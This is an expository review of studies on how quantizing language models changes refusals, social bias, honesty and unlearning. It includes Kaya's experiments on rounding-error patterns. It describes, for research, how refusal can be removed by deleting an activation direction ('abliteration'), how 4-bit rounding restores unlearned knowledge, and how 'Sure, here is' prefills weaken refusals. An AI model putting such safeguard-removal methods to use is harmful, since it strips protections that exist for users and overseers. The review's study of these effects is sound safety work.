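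The two scores don't measure quite the same thing. *UniComp* averages scores for resisting jailbreaks, refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones. A model that refused more harmless requests would lose points, so GPTQ's low scores don't by themselves show that it complied with more harmful ones. Poor labelling is a less likely explanation, because the two automatic judges agreed with human labels on 97% and 91% of a sample of 200 replies.

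Quantization can also look worse on prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) tested models on harmful prompts with random changes, such as deleted characters. Quantizing both weights and activations to 8 bits preserved safety, but 4-bit weights tended to reduce it, by 10.5% for Llama 3. Random changes may push a prompt closer to the line between refusal and compliance, where rounding is more likely to change the outcome. Model size had a larger effect than quantization. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 was 23.2% less safe on average than the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

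*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that compression systematically weakens a model's safeguards. It gives the example of a model that refuses a request at 16 bits but writes a working attack at 4 bits, without any jailbreak. This shows that quantization can remove a refusal, which nobody in this debate disputes, but a single example can't show that lost refusals outnumber gained ones. In most of the audits that count both, many of the changes cancel out.

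Other evidence is pessimistic. Kadadekar's 51-row audit is less favourable to AWQ and GPTQ than Prasad and Pal are, and *Q-resafe* (2025) reports larger safety losses at lower bit widths. Kaya instead compares rounding with random weight changes of matching size.

### Human labels and harder questions

Kharinaev and colleagues thought existing question sets were too easy to show which builds were good and which were bad, so they assembled OpenSafetyMini, a set of 1,067 challenging, hand-checked questions. The latest version of their study covers 66 quantized variants of four models and includes human labels for 4,268 replies. It tests four methods that round a finished model and two that train the model further while accounting for the rounding.

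The quantization methods that included further training produced less safe models. This may have little to do with rounding, because further training on ordinary instructions can weaken refusals by itself.

No quantization method was the safest for every model and precision. Among the 4-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B, QUIK, which rounds activations as well as weights, produced the safest, and AWQ did noticeably worse. For Mistral-7B, AWQ did best and QUIK worst. Someone who tested only one of these models would therefore have chosen the wrong method for the other.

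The Mistral model quantized with QUIK also did poorly on ordinary questions. Its accuracy on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, was 51.9%, compared with 71.8% at full precision and 70.8% with AWQ. Its poor safety score may therefore reflect general damage to the model. For Llama, however, QUIK's 4-bit version was the safest, though it was slightly less accurate than the others, at 65.5% compared with 67.2% for AWQ.

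The format of the test made a large difference too. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety, the 4-bit builds scored slightly better than the originals on average. But SafetyBench scores didn't distinguish the normal Llama model from an "abliterated" copy, which had been altered to stop it refusing. The altered copy was easy to identify from its written replies to OpenSafetyMini. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can identify the safe answer, so a model can do well on them even after losing most of its refusals.

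### Larger models and other kinds of behaviour

There is very little evidence on how quantizing the weights affects refusals in models with more than 30 billion parameters. *UniComp* compressed models with up to 70 billion parameters, as well as reasoning models of several sizes, but tested safety only in the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In its capability tests, larger models generally lost less performance, while quantization lowered the smallest reasoning models' scores on school maths problems by up to 30%. Refusals may follow the same pattern. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) measured refusals in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but quantized the KV cache rather than the weights.

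Researchers have studied social bias more than any other behaviour besides refusal. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions. Up to 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased after quantization, with no change in the overall bias score. The switches happened mostly where the original model was uncertain. Refusals show the same pattern, with many individual replies changing but the overall rate shifting little, which suggests that the cause is not specific to safety training.

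Overall fairness scores can fall as well. In *UniComp*, the three quantized Llama builds kept between 67.5% and 77.5% of the original's fairness score, although two of them kept nearly all of its safety score. Qwen's fairness score was unchanged or slightly better with AWQ, but fell to 71.9% with GPTQ and 67.0% with SmoothQuant. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) point out in *Quantization Undoes Alignment* that most studies compare full precision with only one quantized version, which can't show whether a loss is gradual or begins abruptly at some precision. So they tested three models for bias at several precisions.

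There is less evidence on honesty. *UniComp* combines factual errors, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) into one truthfulness score, and quantized models kept 91% to 95% of the original models' score. The combined score could hide a large change in sycophancy. There seem to be no comparable audits of agentic misbehaviour, such as a model exceeding its permissions while using software tools. Refusal tests are a poor substitute because an agent can misbehave during a harmless task that it has no reason to refuse.

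Refusal counts also don't show why a build stopped refusing. It may still detect that a request is dangerous but comply anyway, or it may no longer detect the danger. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) try to tell these cases apart by examining a model's internal state just before it starts to reply. At each layer, they list the 100 words or word pieces that the model ranks as most likely, and count those related to refusal, risk or illegality. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt produces a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless prompt that sounds dangerous. A score of 0.5 means that the count separates the two kinds of prompt no better than chance.

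Prosvirnin and colleagues applied this method to six models with up to 9 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and found that the effects differed substantially between precisions. The method doesn't use written replies or a judge, so it avoids labelling errors. But it can't replace a refusal test, because a model can score well on it and still give a harmful answer.

### Results at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

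The audits largely agree that average safety barely changes at 8 bits. Hong and colleagues, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* and the FP8 result for Gemma all support this, across models from different years. The exception is the SmoothQuant build of Gemma, whose problems would be obvious to anyone who read a few of its replies. Kaya's measurements showed that the outcome for an individual prompt can still flip at 8 bits.

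A competent 4-bit AWQ build of a model that refuses reliably usually stays within a few points of the original. The audits conflict on GPTQ, which did no measurable harm to Gemma but lowered Llama's and Qwen's safety scores by 13% to 16% in *UniComp*. They also conflict on how the methods rank, and the safest method appears to depend on the model. Weak models are the main concern at 4 bits, although the evidence for this comes largely from SmolLM3-3B.

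Fewer audits cover 3 bits, and the rounding method matters more there. Hong and colleagues found that scores collapsed in two areas with GPTQ but fell much less with AWQ. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143* covers GGUF builds of models with up to 14.8 billion parameters under greedy decoding. It places the collapse lower, describing the effect on safety as catastrophic below Q3_K_S, the small variant of the 3-bit format. Part of this difference may arise because GGUF builds typically use more bits per weight than their names suggest.

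At 2 bits, serious losses are common but not universal. Kharinaev and colleagues found a large drop on multiple-choice safety questions for Llama and a mild one for Mistral. The quantization method mattered here too. AQLM, which rounds weights in groups instead of one at a time, was more stable than QuIP#, another method designed for very low precision. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 65.3% with AQLM and to 61.7% with QuIP#.

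## Can benchmark scores hold while refusals fall?

After 4-bit quantization, some small models stopped refusing most of the harmful requests they used to refuse, while their writing-quality scores stayed level or rose. A good benchmark score therefore can't replace a safety test. Some researchers go further and claim that compression damages safety behaviour more than capability, but the evidence is mixed, partly because the two are hard to compare.

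### Comparing refusals with exam scores

Suppose that quantization lowers a model's MMLU score from 70% to 65% and its refusal rate from 98% to 93%. Both fell by 5 points. But each MMLU question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, allow for this by measuring how much of the original ability above chance remains:

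c = (score after − chance score) / (score before − chance score)

Here c is 40/45, so the model has lost 11% of its ability above chance but only 5% of its refusals. The share of harmful requests it fails to refuse, however, has grown three and a half times, from 2 in 100 to 7 in 100. Depending on the measure, safety fell less than capability, by the same amount, or far more.

A refusal rate near 100% can also hide a weaker tendency to refuse. Under greedy decoding, the rate won't fall until a compliant opening becomes more likely than a refusing one. A model could go from strongly favouring refusal to barely favouring it and still score the same on a test made of openly harmful requests.

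The format of a test also affects how much ability a model appears to lose. In many exams the model chooses an answer, whereas in a refusal test it writes one. Wang and Bagci damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning and GPTQ, and tested them on 16 tasks in four formats. The remaining ability roughly followed exp(−nh), where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in that format. Under compression, n was typically 1.4 times as large for writing an answer as for choosing it, and 6.5 times as large for writing it twice in a fixed template. So a model that keeps 80% of its ability when it chooses an answer should keep about 73% when it writes one and 23% when it fills in the template. Researchers who compare written refusals with multiple-choice scores could therefore mistake an effect of the format for a weakness of safety training.

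Perplexity is even further removed from refusal, because it averages over every token in a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains one refusal, and quantization cuts the probability of the refusal's first token from 60% to 40%. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by only 0.04%, although the model may open with a compliant answer instead.

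*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) points out that increases and decreases in token probabilities also cancel out in perplexity. It recommends reporting KL divergence as well, which measures how far the original and compressed models' probabilities differ. But according to research cited in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), KL divergence tracks how much two models disagree, not in which direction. It can therefore warn that answers have changed, but it can't show whether the compressed model has become more compliant.

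### Kadadekar's "hidden danger" builds

Kadadekar tested whether a check of writing quality could replace a safety test. The audit covers 51 configurations, including baselines, of six models from four families, with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. These include up to seven GGUF precisions per model, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. Each configuration was tested on about 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The quality scores were BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference text, ROUGE-L, which measures how much the two share the same words in the same order, and a coherence score.

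A build counts as a "hidden danger" if its quality stays within 2 points of the baseline, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine builds met these criteria. A tenth, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, narrowly missed them because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
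| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are on the list. The two builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B are missing only because their quality collapsed along with their refusals, which an ordinary check would detect. GGUF builds did much better. At Q4_K_M and higher precisions, no build's refusal rate changed by more than 2.73 points as measured by the judge model, although one of the six Q4_K_M builds failed Kadadekar's wider set of checks.

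The judge was Gemma 3 12B. Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 items, and it agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them (a kappa of 0.873). None of the ten builds changed category. No human checked the labels, but the quirks of one judge are unlikely to have produced the largest losses.

The smaller losses are less certain. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.18 points, so Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S would not reach the 10-point threshold. The audit also counted refusals with a keyword search, and for Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M that count differed from the judge's by 65 points. The refusal figures in the table do not match the judge's, which suggests that they come from the keyword search. If so, a change in Mistral's wording could account for some of its losses.

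The quality scores are a bigger weakness. BERTScore and ROUGE-L measure similarity to a reference text. Llama-3.2-1B gained more than 8 points of BERTScore after 4-bit rounding, which probably doesn't mean the model improved. Rounding may have changed only the length or style of its replies. Kadadekar also ran MMLU and a science exam, but the hidden-danger rule didn't use them. The audit therefore shows that similarity scores can miss a collapse in refusals, but not that these builds kept their knowledge.

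Kadadekar also examined whether quality and safety rise and fall together as precision changes. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. The correlation between BERTScore and refusal, for example, was positive in three models and negative in three. However, about 97% of pairings would split this way if the sign were random in each of six models. The result counts against a dependable link between quality and safety, but it doesn't show that the two really move in opposite directions in some models.

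The wording of refusals was a better warning sign. Builds that refused less often also tended to drop their standard opening and begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score that combines four such changes flagged all ten builds in the table and rated 23 of the 45 quantized configurations as low-risk. The variety of openings alone flagged nine of the ten. Kadadekar set the cut-offs using these same builds, so the score may work less well on others.

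### Suppressed knowledge that returned at 4 bits

Quantization can also undo unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six unlearning methods to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the weights. With the methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding.

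One of these methods cut a model's score for reciting the novels from 99.8 to 13.0. Rounding to 4 bits raised it back to 75.6, which is 89% of the score of a 4-bit copy that had not undergone unlearning. The model's score on related material it was supposed to remember also rose, from 33.7 to 51.3. A tester who looked only at this second score would have concluded that quantization had improved the model. At 8 bits, the recitation score was 12.4, close to the 13.0 at full precision.

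Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes each weight. The methods keep these changes small to protect the rest of the model, so rounding can give the old and new weights the same value. In their example, the largest weight in a group is 200, so the allowed values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 4, both versions become 0 at 4 bits, but they become 3.1 and 4.7 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, a change of 1 would alter the rounded value of only about one weight in 25. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation.

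Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, saw the same failure on the news articles, where retained knowledge rose from about 13% to 54%. They propose that this also happens because unlearning tends to end at a point where the knowledge stays suppressed only while the weights hardly change, so even a small change to them can bring it back.

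Newer methods avoid much of the problem. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This kept recitation of the novels low after rounding, but in one case the model's truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2. When Wang and colleagues combined their method with others that protect the model's other abilities, it lowered 4-bit scores on questions about the news articles from just over 50 to between 28 and 34. A 4-bit model that had never seen the articles scored 36.0 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so little of the targeted knowledge seems to remain. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) and *KUDA* (2026) also report forgetting that survives 4-bit rounding. *KUDA* includes tests of hazardous knowledge, and its 4-bit models lost some general ability.

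Refusal training could be vulnerable in the same way if it changed the weights very little. But most audited 4-bit chat models still refuse most harmful requests, so rounding doesn't generally erase safety training. The unlearning results show that rounding can erase a small, late change to a model while scores rise on related material the model was meant to keep. General ability, as measured by MMLU, fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points after rounding for the four unlearning methods whose MMLU scores Zhang and colleagues report on the novels.

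### Refusals that outlasted exam scores

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model than any in Kadadekar's audit, at precisions from 16 bits down to about 1 bit per weight. The precisions below are measured averages, so the files labelled "4-bit" and "2-bit" are listed at 5.2 and 2.8 bits.

| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
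| Unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Open-ended answers with a stereotype, independent judge | no figure | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| The same answers, Qwen3-8B as judge | no figure | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

At the lowest precision, accuracy fell by 7 points while the refusal rate fell by only 0.2 points. The harmful requests in this row are direct, and a model that refuses 98% of them may still have weakened in ways this test doesn't detect.

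The same model did badly on open-ended requests in eight languages that could be answered with a stereotype. The independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found stereotypes in about a quarter of the answers. The refusal test did not reveal this problem, and neither did the multiple-choice test, in which the model almost always avoided the biased option. Gemma-4-31B showed a similar gap.

The abstract of *QuantiBias* calls increased bias the principal side effect of quantization, but Ferrara leaves open whether stronger compression raises the rate of stereotyping. The rate rose steadily when Qwen3-8B labelled the responses, but Qwen3-8B belongs to the same family as the tested model, and on a smaller sample its labels were unrelated to those of two independent judges. When Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the responses, the rate barely changed. The published results also have no 16-bit figure for these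 requests, so they can't show whether the original model produced fewer stereotypes than its 4-bit copy. Tests of five smaller models were inconclusive because every change was within the margin of error.

A second set of open-ended prompts gives more support for an increase in bias. The independent judge rated 13.5% of continuations as biased with the 4-bit file and 23.0% with the 2-bit file, and Qwen3-8B's ratings also showed an increase. The effect may therefore depend on the kind of prompt.

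### Opposite changes inside one average

Like average refusal rates, average bias scores can hide changes. Hua and colleagues compared average scores before and after quantization, and only 11.4% changed significantly after they corrected for the number of tests. The significant changes were split about equally between increases and decreases.

The averages hid larger changes for particular groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers fell by 10.3% in questions about short people and rose by 7% in questions about men. Across all ten models in the study, the changes for these groups were −1.1% and +1.6%.

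Changes in opposite directions don't always cancel. Rath and Maliakkal gave three models 12,148 questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, so the right answer was always "unknown". They asked each question five times at each precision. Among questions that never drew a stereotyped answer at full precision, 2.2% to 5.6% drew at least one at 4 bits, depending on the model, and 6.0% to 21.1% did so at 3 bits. Random sampling can explain only a little of this, because the share at 8 bits was below 1% in every model.

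Among questions that had almost always drawn a stereotyped answer, the share of such answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. But far more questions had started out with unbiased answers, and the increase in stereotyped answers among those outweighed the fall. Over all the questions, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

Perplexity was a poor guide to which model had changed most. At 3 bits, it rose by 27.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, which gave stereotyped answers to 6.0% of the questions it had previously answered without bias. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose by only 10.2%, but the share of stereotyped answers was 17.7%. Perplexity did reflect some of the damage, however. The paper's abstract puts the increase at 4 bits below 3% for all three models, but its detailed results give 4.0%, 2.8% and 10.5%.

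### How far the general claim survives

Few studies measure capability and safety on the same builds in the same format. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) did so for Qwen3-4B in *Jagged Robustness*, using 300 questions per test. On the multiple-choice tests, plain 4-bit rounding lowered general and ethical scores by similar amounts, such as 4.4 points on MMLU and 5.4 on moral judgement.

In written replies, the model fulfilled more of the requests that called for deception (up 11 percentage points) and more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench (up 4.3 points). With 300 prompts, chance could easily produce the 4.3-point change. The model's success rate on ordinary user requests fell by 8.3 points. The AWQ build followed instructions less well than the original but fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests.

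In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit rounding weakened both refusals and benchmark performance. The share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, according to the judge, rose by 21 points, and its score on programming problems fell by 32 points. Agnihotri and colleagues also classed 42% of its replies to harmful requests as incoherent because they were so repetitive.

Capability can even fall while refusals increase. Kaya found that Llama-3.2-3B, when quantized to 4 bits, became slightly worse at predicting the original model's replies to harmless prompts, while its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

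So compression doesn't consistently harm safety more than capability. Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2 refused less often after compression, a change that a quality check would have missed. Qwen3.6-27B kept its refusals while its exam score fell, and Qwen3-1.7B declined on both. A narrower claim is much better supported, that neither a capability score nor perplexity can show which of these has happened to a particular build. Refusal tests have a similar limit, because a build can pass them and still produce stereotypes.

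How firmly a model holds a behaviour may matter more than whether the behaviour concerns safety. Wang and Bagci measured this for exam tasks as a margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and the best wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model. Ferrara applies the same idea to safety, with the probability that rounding overturns a behaviour given by

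P = Φ(−m/σ)

Here m is the margin, σ is the typical size of the disturbance that rounding causes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin three times the size of the disturbance gives a 0.1% probability that rounding changes the outcome, and a margin half its size gives 31%. Rounding could therefore change a refusal with a small margin before it changes the answer to an easy exam question, though a refusal with a large margin could survive rounding that changes the answer to a difficult one. Neither study measured the margins of both refusals and exam answers in the same model, so this remains a hypothesis.

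Results from one model may not carry over to another. Wang and Bagci found that exam tasks failed in much the same order across models under two pruning methods, with typical correlations above 0.9, but the correlation was only about 0.1 under GPTQ.

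## Why do different 4-bit builds behave differently?

Two 4-bit builds of the same model can be the same size and predict text about equally well, yet one may refuse more often than the original while the other doesn't. Kaya's experiments suggest, at least for two small models, that the outcome depends on which weights the software happened to round up and which it rounded down. If any disturbance of that size weakened refusal, all the builds should refuse less often than the original.

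### How a model refuses

While a model reads a request, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and every layer adds to that list. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in this space largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the method. They average the activations (μ) over a set of harmful instructions, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

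r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Each layer and token position gives a candidate for r, and the researchers keep the one that does best in two tests. Deleting the part of the activations that points along r should make the model fulfil harmful requests, and adding r should make it refuse harmless ones. If x is an activation and r̂ is r scaled to a length of one, the deletion is

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

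The "abliterated" models mentioned earlier, which no longer refuse, come from this kind of deletion.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal occupies a cone containing many directions, not just one, according to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026). *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a paper on the KV cache, treats the single direction and the cone as ends of a spectrum, with different models at different points along it.

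To find the weights behind refusal, Zong and colleagues copied parts of a safety-trained model into a model of the same design without that training, then tested it on requests that only the trained model had refused. In a pair based on Qwen, copying the MLP weights, which process each token separately, restored 27 of 30 refusals on AdvBench. Copying the attention weights, which move information between tokens, restored 10. In a pair based on Llama, the counts were 17 and 0. Within the MLP weights, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful block in all six searches. Rounding errors in some parts of a model may therefore affect refusal much more than errors elsewhere.

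Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, a finding Kaya attributes to Qi and colleagues (2025). Rounding can therefore remove a refusal just by changing how the reply begins, without damaging the model's knowledge of what is harmful.

These findings may mean that refusal is generally fragile. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Aligned but Fragile* that safety training may leave a sharp boundary between refusing and complying, which small changes to the weights or activations can push a model across. If so, random noise in the weights should weaken refusals much as rounding does, which researchers can test.

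### Requests that a model only just refuses

The decision margin, described earlier for exam answers, also applies to refusals. Here the margin m can be defined as the score of the best refusing first token minus the score of the best compliant one. Under greedy decoding, the opening switches between refusing and complying only if rounding changes the sign of m.

Rounding could affect the margins in several ways, which one formula can combine:

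m′ = c·m + b + ε

Here ε is noise that varies from request to request. It flips some narrow refusals into compliance and some narrow compliance into refusal, so it mostly changes which requests the model refuses and has less effect on how many. An offset b moves every margin in the same direction, which changes the overall refusal rate.

If c is below 1, the margins shrink. Under greedy decoding, shrinking alone doesn't change the opening, because 0.8m has the same sign as m. But under sampling, it works like a higher temperature. In the earlier example, shrinking the margin from 3 to 2.4 raises the chance of a compliant opening at a temperature of 1 from 4.7% to 8.3%, the same as raising the temperature to 1.25.

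Researchers disagree about which of these effects dominates. According to Kaya, a study of 16 models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decisions more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear, as in the c·m term above.

The noise account fits reward models, which score replies during training, well. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) compares each margin with the typical size of the noise for that model and quantizer. In each of 30 combinations, at least 88.9% of the flips happened where the original margin was less than twice the typical noise. The account fits language models acting as judges less well. For a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of the judgements would flip, but 37.6% did. Judgements flipped even at margins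 of three to five times the typical noise, where random noise should change almost nothing.

Razan and Shivam (2026) compared how random weight noise and real 4-bit rounding errors affect refusals, using the margin on the first token. Kaya reports that the noise model predicted too few flips, but that the refusals that broke were the ones with the narrowest margins in the original model.

A similar pattern appears in agents, which are models that use software tools. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports that only 0.18% of quantized agents' failures were new, and the rest were mistakes the original agents already made occasionally. But an agent's original failure rate didn't always predict how much quantization would increase its failures. In one test, two versions of Gemma 4 both failed on about 19% of calls at full precision, but quantization multiplied the failures of one by about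 2.5 and those of the other by only 1.05.

Margins also leave open which way the refusal rate will move. Kaya's study addresses that directly.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, fixing the main tests in advance. mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers, produced the standard 4-bit build by rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value in groups of 64.

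In the forced-start setting, the model received one of 562 harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply written by an abliterated copy of the same model. In the free-start setting, it received jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself.

The 8-bit builds, used as a comparison, changed the label of up to 10% of the forced-start prompts without detectably changing the rate of harmful replies. The 4-bit builds changed 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% of the labels for the three models. Even two sampled runs of the unchanged 16-bit weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, so Kaya looked for net shifts in the rate of harmful replies instead of counting changed labels.

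With a forced start, only Qwen2.5-3B changed by more than chance could explain. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, with 68 prompts switching from harmless to harmful replies and 33 switching the other way. Llama-3.2-3B had no net change, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell by 1.6 points.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift depends heavily on how the replies are labeled. It was 6.2 points using the judge model's labels, 11.0 using those from Llama Guard (a classifier for unsafe text), and 19.4 using human labels. Part of the gap comes from the cut-off replies mentioned earlier, many of which the judge model did not label as harmful.

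But the human figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points. Kaya, the only human annotator, labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's labels differed, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge labelled neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 represents about 16 prompts, so a single label can move the estimate by nearly 3 points. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, because among the 101 pairs Kaya marked only the 4-bit reply as harmful in 34 cases and only the original model's reply in 9.

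With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B shifted instead, and in the opposite direction. Its 10-point drop in compliance, described earlier, was measured on 400 jailbreak prompts. The model stopped complying with 54 of them and started complying with 13. Kaya had first noticed the drop on 200 other prompts and used the 400 to check it. The check was worthwhile because Qwen3-4B's compliance had risen by 10.0 points on the first set but rose by only 3.8 on the second, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift.

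This did not make Llama's 4-bit build safer, because the build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Its refusal rate on the plainly worded safe requests in XSTest hardly changed, so it seems to have become more likely to refuse requests because of the jailbreak style itself. The harmless-request comparison was not planned in advance, so it provides weaker evidence than there is for the main drop.

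Kaya also ran the 400 jailbreak prompts with each reply already started with "Sure, here is". Llama's shift almost disappeared (−1.3 points), which fits the finding that safety training acts mostly on the opening of a reply. Qwen2.5-3B fits that finding less well. It showed no significant shift on those prompts either, and its forced-start shift was largest after the opening written by the abliterated model.

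### Errors of the same size in other patterns

Kaya made fake rounding errors to test whether the size of the error could explain these shifts. Some were mirrored, meaning the real error with its sign reversed. In the earlier example, rounding turned a weight of 0.12 into 0.10, an error of −0.02, so the mirrored error turns it into 0.14. Kaya also shuffled the real errors among the weights in each group, replaced them with random Gaussian noise of the same overall size, and added half or twice the real error.

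Some simple mathematics shows what to expect. For small errors, the change in a request's margin is approximately

Δm ≈ Σⱼ gⱼeⱼ

where eⱼ is the error in weight j and gⱼ is how strongly the margin depends on that weight. Reversing every error reverses the change, and halving every error halves it. After shuffling, the errors no longer line up with the same weights, so the changes should average out near zero over many shuffles, although any one shuffle may land on either side. If only the size of the error mattered, the mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian versions would all shift a model about as much as the real build does, in the same direction.

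The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points, for the two models that had shifted:

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
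| Gaussian noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The pattern of the error determines which direction a model moves, and the size of the error affects how far. The six shuffled and Gaussian builds average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, so errors of this size don't push either model consistently in one direction. Scaling the real error changes the results almost linearly, by +4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen and −7.2 for Llama. Neither mirrored build differs significantly from the original, but both differ clearly from the real 4-bit builds.

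These results are evidence against the idea that any disturbance weakens refusal, at least for noise of this size in these two models. Larger noise may well damage the model more generally. Kaya cites Peng and colleagues (2024), who found that random weight changes up to a certain size leave a model's average safety intact.

The case is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled builds average −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and up to a third of that shift doesn't reverse when the error is reversed. Its six random builds also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The real build is a little under two standard deviations from their average, so a random pattern with as large an effect would be unusual but plausible. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern matters, but not that rounding produces especially harmful patterns.

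Six random versions is a small sample, but it is much better than one. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) made a similar comparison using multiple-choice questions. With two random draws of noise at the same level, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% and 33.4%, and the real 4-bit build scored between them. A researcher with only one of those draws could have concluded that rounding was worse than noise or better than noise, depending on the draw.

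General damage to the model doesn't explain the shifts either. Adding half the real quantization error to Llama raised its perplexity on the original model's own replies by only about 0.5%, which most checks wouldn't detect, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points.

### Builds with nearly the same number of bits

If the pattern of rounding matters, quantizers that round differently should shift behaviour differently, even when they use about the same number of bits. Kaya compared several of the methods introduced earlier, along with MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, on the same two tests.

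| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | unusable build | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |

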